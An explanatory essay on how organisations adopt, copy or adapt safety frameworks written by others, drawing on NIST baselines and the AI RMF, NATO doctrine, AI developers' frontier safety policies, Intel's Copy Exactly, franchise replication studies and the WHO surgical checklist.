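# Adapting safety frameworks written by other organisations

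## What borrowed safety frameworks contain and how organisations take them up

A safety framework is a document that sets out which risks an organisation manages, how it judges them, what it must do about them and who decides. Armies, government departments, hospitals and AI companies work under such documents. Many of them took a framework that another body had written, sometimes for a very different setting, and either put it into force unchanged or changed it first. The body that wrote the framework is the source body, and the one that takes it up is the adopting organisation. Adaptation covers whatever the adopting organisation changes, adds or leaves out to make the framework suit its own work.

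Three organisations come up repeatedly as sources of borrowed frameworks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US Department of Commerce agency whose work includes writing security guidelines for federal computer systems. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance whose members agree common standards and doctrine so that their forces can operate together. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems and has piloted risk assessments with several of the companies that build them.

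### Laws, standards and doctrine

A framework binds only those required to follow it by a law, a contract, an order or their own promise. This differs from a law, which binds everyone it covers and which the state can punish people for breaking.

The same framework can be compulsory for one organisation and optional for another. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) assigns controls, meaning protective measures such as logging access, to computer systems according to how much harm a security failure would do. Each default set of controls is called a baseline. NIST describes its guidelines as nonregulatory, but the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a White House budget office circular require federal agencies to apply a minimum set of the controls. A private clinic may use as much or as little of the document as it likes. Neither the act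 nor the circular makes the separate privacy baseline compulsory for agencies, and national security systems fall outside the act's requirements.

California took another route with Senate Bill 53, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) quotes in its December 2025 version. The statute requires large developers of the most capable AI models to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks. Each framework must cover certain topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer sets those thresholds.

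Some documents are both safety frameworks and technical standards, but "standard" is the narrower term. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, define a standard in *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005) as a document that a recognised body approves after reaching consensus, and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A safety framework needs neither consensus nor a recognised body, so an AI developer can write one alone and rewrite it the next year. A standard need not deal with risk or say who makes decisions (one of ISO/IEC's examples concerns divers' watches).

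Military doctrine gives its readers much more latitude than a developer has after promising to withhold a model until certain protections are in place. Under the definition in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine Development* (2019), doctrine consists of fundamental principles by which forces guide their actions, and it is "authoritative but requires judgement in application". A commander who departs from it for a good reason is still using it properly. NATO separates doctrine from policy, which lays down what forces must and must not do. The distinction is not entirely clear, though, because allied joint doctrine becomes an operational standard once NATO formally issues it.

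### The eight parts of a framework

Most safety frameworks contain some version of the following eight parts, though few use these names and some leave a part out.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which organisations, systems and activities the framework covers | NIST writes its baselines for federal information systems, and other guidance covers national security systems |
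| Principles | The general aims that guide decisions where no specific rule applies | Protection should be in proportion to risk |
| List of risks | The harms the organisation undertakes to manage | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the commonest in AI developers' policies |
| Thresholds | The point at which a risk calls for stronger protection | Low, moderate and high impact levels for computer systems |
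| Controls | The protective measures themselves | Securing an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) against theft |
| Evidence required | What the organisation must find out or show, and when | Tests of a model during training, before release and after it |
| Decision rights | Who approves, who can stop an activity and who grants exceptions | Responsible officials approve a system's security plan, including the reasons for any control left out |
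| Update rules | When and how the framework changes | NATO staggers the review of its joint doctrine over five years |

Thresholds deserve a closer look, because much of the rest depends on them. For a federal computer system the rule is simple enough to write as a formula. The agency rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity (the information being correct and unaltered) and of availability, each as low, moderate or high. The system then takes the highest of its three ratings:

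impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

Suppose an agency runs a public weather service that pilots rely on. Nothing on it is secret, so confidentiality rates low, while integrity might rate moderate and availability high. Because one of the three rates high, the agency must treat the whole system as high-impact and start from the largest security baseline. NIST's reason is that in most cases a compromise of one property ends up affecting the others.

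AI developers mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR quotes, if it can give a person with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

This threshold is harder to apply than the federal one. An agency can rate its own system by thinking through the consequences of a failure, whereas a developer has to test the model thoroughly enough that a weak result reflects the model's limits rather than a careless test. The threshold therefore depends on the framework's rules for evidence. It also depends on decision rights, since a threshold changes nothing if nobody has the authority to hold a model back. An organisation gains little by borrowing the wording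 of a threshold without the testing rules.

METR's comparison of twelve AI companies' policies suggests that these parts appear unevenly in practice. METR checked for nine elements, which correspond to thresholds, controls, evidence, decision rights and update rules. All twelve policies describe measures to prevent misuse of a released model, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it.

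These counts measure whether a part is present, not how strong it is, so a vague sentence and a detailed procedure may score the same. Frameworks with the same parts can also offer different protection because they cover different risks. Google DeepMind's list includes chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), while the list from G42, an Emirati company, covers biological threats and offensive hacking. Cohere, a Canadian developer, addresses malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

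### Four ways of taking a framework up

An adopting organisation has roughly four options, which run from least to most rewriting:

- Adoption unchanged puts the framework into force as written. A national standards body, for instance, can issue a notice declaring an international standard to be a national one.
- Adoption with marked additions keeps the source text whole and sets the adopting organisation's own passages beside it. Britain issues some NATO publications with extra paragraphs that carry the label "UK".
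- Tailoring changes the framework under rules that the source body itself wrote for the purpose. A US agency may start from a NIST baseline, leave out a control that does not apply to its system, and record the reason in the system's security plan.
- Writing a new compatible document means starting afresh but staying close enough to the source for people to compare the two. Amazon wrote its own policy for its most capable models, with "Critical Capability Thresholds" that do the same job as the thresholds in other developers' policies.

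ISO/IEC classify national versions of international standards in a similar way, as identical, modified or not equivalent. An identical version may contain small editorial changes, such as "elevators" for "lifts" or a decimal point for a decimal comma. It must meet the vice versa principle, which means that anything acceptable under the international standard is acceptable under the national one, and the other way round. A modified version does not meet this principle. It may require more or less than the original, change part of it, or offer an alternative of equal status, provided it identifies and explains each technical difference and remains easy to compare with the original.

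ISO/IEC distinguish "modified" standards from "not equivalent" ones mainly by whether a reader can see the changes, and less by how large the changes are. Suppose a national body reprints an international standard in full and adds some technical requirements. If it lists and explains the additions, the result is a modified standard. If it does not, ISO/IEC class the result as not equivalent, which does not count as adoption. Most new compatible documents would also fall outside ISO/IEC's idea of adoption, because nobody has marked where they differ from the source.

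ISO/IEC give two arguments for being so strict. The first concerns trade. Two countries may each make changes that seem trivial but add up until neither accepts the other's version. This has less force for an organisation adapting a framework for internal use, which may not need its version to be interchangeable with anyone else's. The second is that people keep asking whether a visible deviation is still necessary, so it tends to disappear over time, while a hidden one can survive long after its reason has gone. ISO/IEC offer this as reasoning about how committees behave, not as a measured result, but it seems as plausible for a hospital or an army as for a standards body.

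ISO/IEC are strict about marking changes, but they accept that national security, the protection of health, safety or the environment, and basic differences of climate, geography or technology can justify a departure. They ask countries to keep departures to a rational minimum. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade recognises the same grounds.

Copyright can also limit which frameworks an organisation may adapt. NIST's baselines are not copyrighted in the United States, so anyone there may adapt them. NATO requires outsiders to get permission before adapting its doctrine publication, but member and partner nations need permission only for commercial sale.

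### Why organisations borrow

Legal duty is the most direct reason for an organisation to adopt another's framework. The duty extends beyond government offices, because federal information systems include those that contractors run on an agency's behalf. A software company may have to apply NIST's controls as a condition of a federal contract, even if it has no particular interest in NIST's work.

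Armed forces adopt outside frameworks mainly because they need to work with allies. Officers from different countries serving together in a NATO headquarters cannot each plan by their own national manual, and NATO notes that its operational commands cannot apply national doctrine at all. A shared text gives the officers common terms and planning methods before they meet. Similarly, a common security framework lets one civilian agency accept another's assessment of a system instead of repeating it.

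Organisations also borrow frameworks because developing their own is expensive and takes expertise. The working group behind NIST's baselines drew on civil, defence and intelligence agencies, and the larger catalogue of controls took several years to revise. Few organisations could repeat that work, and they have little reason to try when the result is free. But a borrowed framework provides other people's knowledge of what to do, not the staff to do it. NIST built its baselines assuming that an organisation has the structure and resources to carry out the controls, and it warns that municipalities, first responders and small businesses may not, so the organisations with the most to gain from borrowing may be the least able to use what they borrow.

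The last reason, a wish to look legitimate, is harder to document because organisations rarely give it as their motive. The best-known account is *The Iron Cage Revisited*, in which the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of similarity between organisations. Once a set of organisations forms a recognisable field, managers who rationally try to change their own organisations end up making the whole field more alike. DiMaggio and Powell called this process isomorphism, meaning sameness of form, and described three pressures behind it.

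Coercive pressure comes from the bodies an organisation depends on, above all the state, and from the expectations of the society around it. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. An organisation that cannot tell which methods will achieve its goals copies another that appears to be succeeding. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training carry the same idea of how to do the job properly from one employer to the next. DiMaggio and Powell expected all three pressures to operate even without evidence that the copied form works better.

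*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts one of their own cases, the New York public television station WNET. The station relied on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It also took advice from consultants, who were spreading a few organisational models around the country. They recommended replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and the station came to look like any other broadcaster.

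Different pressures can lead organisations to take up safety frameworks written by others. A contractor that adopts NIST's controls to keep its federal work is under coercive pressure. A new AI company that follows the layout of a larger rival's policy because it is unsure which dangers to test for is responding to mimetic pressure. A security officer who learned one catalogue of controls in an earlier job will probably bring it to the next.

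Still, DiMaggio and Powell were not writing about safety documents, and we can't tell from resemblance alone which pressure caused it, or whether any did. AI developers' policies could look alike because the companies build similar products and worry about the same misuse. Some of the likeness also comes from a public promise. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies.

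## Choosing whether to copy, adapt or write a new framework

An organisation that borrows a framework has to decide how much of it to change, and how soon. It knows its own staff, work and dangers better than the source body does, which is a reason to make changes straight away. But it usually doesn't know which parts of the framework make it effective, which is a reason to wait. Researchers have studied versions of this question in franchises, chip factories, social programmes and operating theatres. Only the operating theatre research involves a safety document, so most of the evidence applies only by analogy.

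### The case for copying first

Suppose a framework has twenty parts, five of them essential, and the adopting organisation can't tell which five. If it changes four parts at random, the chance that it leaves all the essential ones alone is

(15/20) × (14/19) × (13/18) × (12/17) ≈ 0.28

so it will probably disturb something important. A real organisation should do better than picking at random, and some changes to essential parts do no harm. Still, the arithmetic gives a sense of why a handful of reasonable-looking changes can be risky.

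Winter and Szulanski's *Replication as Strategy* (2001) builds a theory of business growth around this problem. A chain of shops first tries out and refines a way of doing business, then reproduces it on a large scale. Ideally the chain would know which features produce its success and where they are worth reproducing, which Winter and Szulanski call the Arrow core, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. In practice it knows much less and has mainly a working shop to learn from. In *Getting It Right the Second Time* (2002), Szulanski and Winter therefore advised managers to copy an existing practice exactly and to modify it only once the copy is running.

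A working original also makes faults easier to find. If a copy fails and differs from the original in one respect, that difference is the likely cause, but if it differs in thirty, no single difference stands out. Szulanski and Jensen's *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (2006) gives the name "presumptive adaptation" to changes that destroy this basis for comparison. It is an in-depth study of one franchise's expansion across borders, and it found that presumptive adaptation stalled the network's growth in the host country, while close adherence to the original practice led to very rapid growth. Because it covers a single franchise, the study is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it is common.

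Szulanski and Jensen's later study, *Growing through copying* (2008), covered the Mail Boxes Etc. franchise in 23 countries. The company sold each "master licensee" the right to build a network in one country and supplied a 52-week plan with 335 steps. According to BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, licensees who followed 33 more steps, about a tenth of the plan, gained 20 more stores over eight years, and those who followed the whole plan gained 163 more than the average licensee, who followed about half of it.

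Two cases show the reasons for these results. The Austrian licensee thought the local market too different from the American one and recruited more educated franchisees, who expected higher returns than the business could provide, and growth slowed. The Canadian licensee had similar doubts but copied the plan for four years before changing anything, and the Canadian network became the company's second largest. After about eight years the benefit of copying faded, and catering to the local market mattered more.

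Evidence from individual shops supports the same conclusion. *Reproducing knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2007) tracked the American outlets of a franchise from 1991 to 2001. The head office recommended twelve products and the share of revenue each should bring in, from 36% for the first to 2% for the last. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, 111 of the nearly 2,500 outlets closed, and an outlet one standard deviation away from the recommended mix was twice as likely to fail. The researchers controlled for size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors.

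None of these studies assigned people at random to copy or to adapt, which leaves room for other explanations. A shop may start selling odd products because it is already failing. A well-funded licensee may find it easier both to complete 335 steps and to open stores. The studies also lacked data on each shop's costs, so they could not show whether some deviation would have been more profitable. Most of this work comes from one small group of scholars studying business services. *Essays on the Replication of Organizational Routines* (Jensen, 2006), from the same group, is less favourable to strict copying. It reports that moderate adaptation went with better performance, although any adaptation early or late in a unit's life did harm. The timing of changes may therefore matter as much as their extent.

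### Copy Exactly at Intel

The chipmaker Intel took copying further than franchises do and could measure the results more closely. In the company's journal, the engineer Chris McDonald traced the method to a change in the technology (Intel, 1998). When chips were simpler, a small team of experts could improve a process while moving it from the development plant to a factory, because there were few variables and faults were easy to trace. As circuits shrank, details that nobody had worried about began to matter, including barometric pressure and, in one case, the length of a cooling hose. The number of experiments needed to find a fault also rose steeply with the number of things that had changed.

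Under the older approach, each factory altered a new process to suit its own methods and then had to learn the same lessons separately. In one generation of chips, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and the factory took about a year to match the development plant's yield (the share of chips that work).

Copy Exactly told engineers to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in a pipe. They could depart from the original only where copying was physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. European factories, for example, had to accommodate a different mains voltage. Engineers then compared the new line with the old at four levels:

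1. the physical inputs, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures
2. the output of each step, such as the thickness of a film
3. small test structures on the chip
4. the finished product

If one level failed to match, the engineers had to find the cause. McDonald warned strongly against adjusting something else to compensate, because that might upset a quantity nobody was measuring. Engineers could still propose improvements, but all sites had to introduce them together, normally within a week.

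Two new factories matched the development plant's yields from the start. When a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal lines, the engineers needed only to check the few known exceptions and look for copying errors. Within a week they found a typing mistake in a process recipe. McDonald thought the traditional approach would have taken many weeks. This is Intel's account of its own method, and the company did not run a factory the old way for comparison, but it does show how close copying makes a fault easier to find.

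People at Intel did not entirely agree on how much to copy. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship centre, an Intel executive recalled being asked whether the 21 people at a meeting could vote on the policy. The executive said yes, but added, "I have 22 votes." Every factory ended up with the same paint and tiles, and many staff resented losing the freedom to tune their own plant. McDonald thought it wasteful to match things that had no effect on the process, and advised against using the method while a technology was still in development.

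### The case for adapting

Copying works only if the new setting resembles the old one in the ways that matter. The resemblance is often doubtful for social programmes, such as parenting courses or drug education in schools, because they depend on local language, habits and services.

*Novel Programs, International Adoptions, or Contextual Adaptations* (Sundell, Beelmann and colleagues, 2015) compared programmes by origin in two collections of evaluations. The German collection held 158 comparisons of prevention programmes for people under 18, a third of them randomised, with outcomes measured within three months. The Swedish collection held 139 trials of psychological and social interventions, nearly 90% of them randomised, with an average follow-up of almost 18 months. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, so 0.25 means the programme group did a quarter of a standard deviation better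 than the comparison group. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Origin of the programme | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Written locally | 0.27 ± 0.05 (116 comparisons) | 0.43 ± 0.08 (96 trials) |
| Imported unchanged | 0.16 ± 0.13 (17) | 0.26 ± 0.16 (32) |
| Imported and adapted | 0.17 ± 0.10 (25) | 0.54 ± 0.26 (11) |

The advantage of adapting over copying is less clear than the Swedish column suggests. A rough calculation from these intervals gives 0.28 ± 0.31 in Sweden and 0.01 ± 0.16 in Germany, so neither country's result is clear on its own. The changes that helped most also differed between the two countries. In Germany, programmes changed for cultural reasons did better than those changed for practical ones, such as saving time (0.25 against 0.06). In Sweden, programmes changed for practical reasons did better, based on two trials.

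Locally written programmes have the most consistent lead, but their developers are also more likely to supervise the trial, an advantage that has little to do with fit. Supervision could improve delivery or bias the results in the programme's favour, and Sundell and colleagues could not separate the two. They regarded their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test, and they did not compare copied and adapted versions of the same programme. Adaptation does not always help. In one earlier study they reviewed, a Swedish team changed the setting, length, group format and content of an American family programme, and the adapted version did no better than usual services in a randomised trial.

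Other reviews look more favourable, but their comparison groups make them weaker evidence for adaptation. Cabassa and Baumann (2013), in *A two-way street*, found average benefits of 0.21 to 0.46 across meta-analyses of culturally adapted mental health treatments. The comparison groups included people on waiting lists and people receiving usual care, as well as people receiving the unadapted treatment. An adapted treatment that beats a waiting list may still be worse than the original. However, *Community cognitive interviewing to inform local adaptations of an e-mental health intervention*, a study in Lebanon, reports that two meta-analyses found larger effects for adapted treatments than for unadapted ones.

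In *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders*, Harper Shehadeh and colleagues found that self-help treatments with more adapted elements tended to have larger effects, though they had few studies to work with. One of their examples comes close to a direct comparison. Depression scores fell by 1.41 standard deviations among users of a thoroughly adapted Chinese version of an Australian programme, and by 1.27 among users of the original. The two groups were different people, and both figures measure change over time without subtracting the change in a control group, so the safest reading is that adaptation did not obviously make the programme less effective.

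Movsisyan, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, described growing evidence that adapted interventions do better than those transferred unchanged. They also described cases where extensive adaptation failed.

Some of the conflict with the franchise studies may come from who makes the changes. In the clinical trials, researchers usually planned changes with the original manual in front of them, while shop owners and licensees often changed things as they went along. Exact copying is also hard to achieve. Sundell and colleagues cite surveys in which between 44% and 88% of the people running a proven programme altered it. An organisation that chooses to copy a framework unchanged may therefore end up adapting it anyway, without a plan or a record.

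### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is the nearest thing to a test of a borrowed safety document. Its 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking whether antibiotics are due, cover three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. In a note on the form, the WHO encourages hospitals to add to the checklist and modify it to fit local practice, but in the accompanying manual it discourages them from removing a safety step just because they currently find it hard to carry out.

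*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. The hospitals included sites in Seattle, London and rural Tanzania, and each adapted the checklist to its own routine. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison at 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had begun to require public reporting of checklist use.

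| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Deaths and complications fell sharply in the eight hospitals, but neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Ontario's sample was far larger, so a small sample can't explain its result. The Ontario odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which is compatible with a worthwhile benefit but not with anything like the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

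Part of the gap arose because Ontario's figures included day surgery and other low-risk operations, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Haynes and colleagues also had staff on site collecting outcomes, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which can miss complications. Haynes and colleagues had no control hospitals, so they could not rule out that their eight hospitals improved partly because staff knew they were being watched, or for reasons unrelated to the checklist.

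Another explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the form without doing much of what it describes. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued this in an editorial published alongside the Ontario study. Hospitals reported almost complete use, but they were reporting on themselves to a government that required it. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of coercive pressure, under which an organisation may adopt the appearance of a practice without much of its substance. Leape's explanation is plausible, but the Ontario data can't confirm it, because nobody observed the operations.

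Neither study compared hospitals that changed the list with hospitals that didn't, so they can't show whether the WHO was right to invite changes. But they suggest that how an organisation introduces a borrowed document can matter at least as much as the wording it keeps.

### Core parts and outer parts

A common compromise is to keep a practice's core parts, which produce its effect, and let adopters change the outer parts, which affect how easily it fits their setting. In the checklist, the language and layout are presumably outer parts. Giving antibiotics on time is almost certainly core, because the drug's effect depends on when it is given. Other items are harder to classify. For example, having team members introduce themselves by name before the first incision may be a formality in a small hospital where everyone knows each other, or it may be what makes a junior nurse willing to speak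 up later.

*Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Organizations and Markets, 2009) uses the furniture chain IKEA as an example of a firm that did not follow the strict sequence of freezing a template and then copying it. Jonsson and Foss (2011) found that IKEA reproduced its basic values and vision uniformly across stores but let pricing and marketing vary, and kept revising the format as it learned. IKEA had decades of experience and many stores to compare, advantages that most organisations adopting a safety framework lack.

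It is easiest to tell core components from the rest after something has gone wrong. At Intel, the length of a cooling hose turned out to be core. Sundell and colleagues remark that developers seldom know the core components of their own programmes, and Jensen told BYU News that nobody knows for sure which of the 335 steps matter.

Testing every part is rarely feasible. A framework with 20 parts has 190 pairs that might depend on each other, and testing each part alone would miss these dependencies. It is easier to ask the source body why it included each part, look for organisations that have dropped a part and see what happened to them, and treat a part as core if nobody can explain it. This last rule will sometimes preserve useless requirements, so it makes most sense early on, before the adopting organisation has its own experience.

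Some settings differ so much that neither copying nor gradual change looks adequate. In *Redesigning routines for replication*, Gupta, Hoopes and Knott argue that firms entering a completely new context may need to redesign a routine before introducing it. The redesign they studied failed, which is a reason not to treat starting afresh as the safe option, though it does not refute their argument.

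### How health bodies decide

Health authorities face this choice constantly, because many countries need guidance on the same diseases and few can afford to write it all. Schünemann, Wiercioch and colleagues (2017) set out a procedure in *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks for adoption, adaptation, and de novo development of trustworthy recommendations*. GRADE is a widely used system for rating medical evidence, and the procedure's name, GRADE-ADOLOPMENT, runs together adoption, adaptation and development. A panel works roughly as follows:

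1. It chooses the questions that matter locally and searches for credible existing guidelines and evidence reviews that address them.
2. For each recommendation, it obtains or builds a table of the considerations behind it. These include the size of the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, what patients value, costs, fairness, and whether the measure is acceptable and feasible.
3. It updates the evidence and adds local information, such as how common the disease is or what a drug costs.
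4. It makes its own judgement on each consideration and compares it with the source panel's.
5. It adopts the recommendation if the judgements lead to the same place, adapts it if they lead elsewhere, and writes a new one if no usable recommendation exists.

Local facts can determine whether a guideline should be copied or adapted. Suppose a foreign guideline recommends a blood-thinning drug for everyone after a certain operation. The drug halves the risk of a dangerous clot and causes 10 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients. In the source country, 4% of these patients get a clot without treatment, so the drug prevents 20 clots per 1,000. In the adopting country, the patients are younger and only 1% get a clot, so the drug prevents 5 per 1,000 while still causing 10 bleeds. If the adopting country's panel considers a clot and a bleed about equally bad, it should not recommend the drug for everyone.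 It might instead recommend it to patients who have had a clot before, if their risk is at least as high as that of the foreign patients. The panel would still be using the evidence that the drug halves the risk, and would change only the recommendation, which depends on the local clot rate.

A panel makes this decision separately for each recommendation, so one guideline can contain adopted, adapted and new ones. The panel's table also preserves the reasons, as other schemes for recording changes aim to do. This takes a good deal of work on every question. Some bodies instead settle part of the decision with a standing rule, as Britain does with its order of preference for NATO doctrine.

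GRADE-ADOLOPMENT and Copy Exactly suit different kinds of material. A recommendation about one drug can often change without affecting a recommendation about another, but the parts of a chip process interact, so judging them separately is dangerous. Safety frameworks contain both kinds of part. An organisation can probably reword its list of contacts without affecting the rest of the framework, but raising a threshold also changes when tests take place and which controls apply.

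### Rare and severe harms

Shops close and surgical patients die often enough for researchers to count them. Many safety frameworks exist to prevent events that an adopting organisation may never see, and here the evidence from shops and clinics becomes much less useful. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group, to detect a fall in risk from p₁ to p₂ with an 80% chance of success, is approximately

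n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%, as in the eight hospitals, takes about 3,600 patients before the change and 3,600 after, close to the number that Haynes and colleagues had. If a severe failure strikes one organisation in a thousand each year, and an adapted framework halves the risk, detecting the improvement would take about 47,000 years of operation under each version, added up across all the organisations using it. Ten years without a severe failure at one organisation are therefore almost no evidence that a change was safe.

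A franchise that adapts badly loses stores and can return to the original plan, but an organisation that removes an essential safety control may discover its mistake only through a disaster. This strengthens the case for copying a framework first, at least when the adaptation would remove controls. Additions are usually safer, though they take up staff time and attention that existing controls may need. The studies of social programmes offer little help with this distinction, because Sundell and colleagues grouped programmes that had dropped material with ones that had added it.

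However, the case for copying depends on having an original that works. Mail Boxes Etc. had successful stores, and Intel had a development line whose yields engineers could measure. INSEAD Knowledge quotes Szulanski on the need to go back to the original and compare it with the copy. If a framework deals with a rare disaster, the source body's clean record may be due more to luck than to the framework. Copying the framework exactly could then just reproduce the source body's guesses, and would not protect an organisation from a danger the source body never considered.

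Checks based on Intel's levels of matching can partly make up for the missing outcomes. An adopting organisation can't judge a framework by waiting to count disasters, but it can check whether it has the staff, equipment and authority that the source body had, and whether each control does its immediate job. For example, a hospital can observe whether teams really pause before the incision, and a company can check whether its alarms reach someone who is allowed to act. These checks show whether an organisation has copied or adapted the framework properly, but not whether the original framework was any good.

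## Checking a framework's assumptions against the new setting

In the blood-thinning drug example, the foreign recommendation failed because fewer patients in the adopting country would have had a clot without the drug. Safety frameworks also depend on local facts. Their writers seldom list these facts, which seem obvious locally, so an adopting organisation usually has to work them out.

### The check, part by part

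Most of the facts concern who uses a system, what they use it for, who could come to harm, what law applies and what staff are available. The adopting organisation can go through the eight parts of a framework in turn. For each part, it should:

1. Write down what the source body must have assumed about these matters for the part to make sense.
2. Find out whether the assumption holds locally, using records, legal advice and the people who do the work.
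3. Keep the part if the assumption holds. If it doesn't, change the part so that it does the same job, or drop it if the danger can't arise.
4. Keep the part for now if nobody can tell, and note what evidence would settle the matter.

An assumption has to be specific enough to turn out false. "Staff are competent" is no use, because everyone will agree with it. "Someone who can interpret the alarm is on duty at night" sends a person to look at the rota. Here are some assumptions that commonly fail:

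| Part | What the source body may have assumed | What to ask in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The organisation builds its own systems | Does it build them, buy them or only use them? |
| Principles | Key words have an agreed legal meaning | Does local law define them differently? |
| List of risks | Harm comes from accidents and criminals | Would an enemy try to make the system fail? |
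| Thresholds | A given error rate does a known amount of damage | Would the same errors do more damage here? |
| Controls | A person has time to check each output | How long do staff have in practice? |
| Evidence required | Testers can examine the system closely | What tests does the supplier allow? |
| Decision rights | One manager can stop the system | Who has that power, and when are they at work? |
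| Update rules | The source body will keep revising the text | Who will revise it if the source body stops? |

Because the parts depend on one another, the organisation should go back over the list once it has made its changes.

The question about law is harder than it looks in defence because a new framework is added to a great deal of existing regulation. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) describe a mixture of binding law and other tools that are decisive without being legally binding. Borrowed terms can conflict with that law. In a policy note, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) cautions against the uncritical use of terms such as "bias mitigation", which may not match international human rights law or the law of armed conflict. For example, a civilian framework may count bias as mitigated when a developer makes a system's errors less uneven across groups, but a court applying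 a ban on discrimination might still find the smaller disparity unlawful.

Decision rights can also depend on a national rule that the adopting organisation doesn't have. The US Department of Defense requires its personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" over AI. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set a standard for commanders who approve AI-recommended strikes. An Australian unit that borrowed the American phrase would therefore have to work out for itself what "appropriate" meant. Finding someone to take responsibility for such a rule would be easier in Britain, where each component of the defence ministry has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

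### How NIST leaves the check to the adopter

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Unlike NIST's security baselines, it assigns no default controls. Instead it sorts the work into four functions, which CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains roughly as follows:

- Govern covers the policies, accountability, resources and culture that the other functions rely on.
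- Map establishes the context in which people will use a system.
- Measure covers analysing, testing and monitoring its risks.
- Manage covers deciding which risks matter most and dealing with them.

NIST divides each function into categories and then into subcategories, which describe outcomes. One outcome under Measure, for instance, is that the organisation has measured a system's performance in conditions similar to those of its deployment. The organisation has to decide what counts as similar, how good the performance must be and who judges the result. Leaving these decisions open makes the framework easy to adopt, since a bank and an army could both accept almost every line, but the framework gives little protection until somebody fills in the details.

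An organisation checks a framework's assumptions against a new setting by writing a profile. NIST defines a use-case profile as a version of its framework for a specific setting, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A profile may be detailed or general, and CSET points out that it can cover an activity, such as purchasing, instead of an AI system.

A current profile describes how the organisation manages risk now, and a target profile describes how it ought to. Comparing the two gives the organisation a list of work to do. Suppose a city council's current profile shows that nobody checks its benefits chatbot after launch, while its target profile includes a monthly review of a sample of answers. The council then knows it needs a reviewer, a way of choosing the sample and someone to act on what the reviewer finds.

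CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* lists what the writer of a profile should state:

- the objective, and what success would look like
- the system, its main capabilities, the expected conditions of use and anything out of scope
- whether the profile is current or target
- the people involved, including those whom the system affects indirectly
- who may sign off tasks and who may accept a risk
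- the decision points in the system's life, the criteria for entering and leaving each, and the staff and equipment needed
- which subcategories matter most to whom, and which requirements nobody may change
- how the organisation will test the profile with its users and when it will update it

CSET uses a system operator as an example of how to rank subcategories. The operator gives high priority to monitoring the system in use, medium priority to measuring performance in realistic conditions, and low priority to rules about tests on human subjects. A research hospital would probably rank the rules about human-subject tests much higher.

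An organisation that completed the template would have recorded most of the local facts that the assumption check needs, but it would need to add headings for applicable law and possible harms. The template also does not ask the writer to compare the setting with anyone else's. That makes sense for NIST's framework, which was not written for a particular setting, but an organisation that borrows a finished profile from another body would need to add the comparison. CSET based the template on conversations with officials and researchers, so it is informed advice rather than a tested method.

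### The DoD Responsible AI Toolkit

DoD added extensive detail to NIST's framework. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Two years later it issued a strategy with 64 lines of work for putting them into practice, and the Responsible AI Toolkit became the main part of this work.

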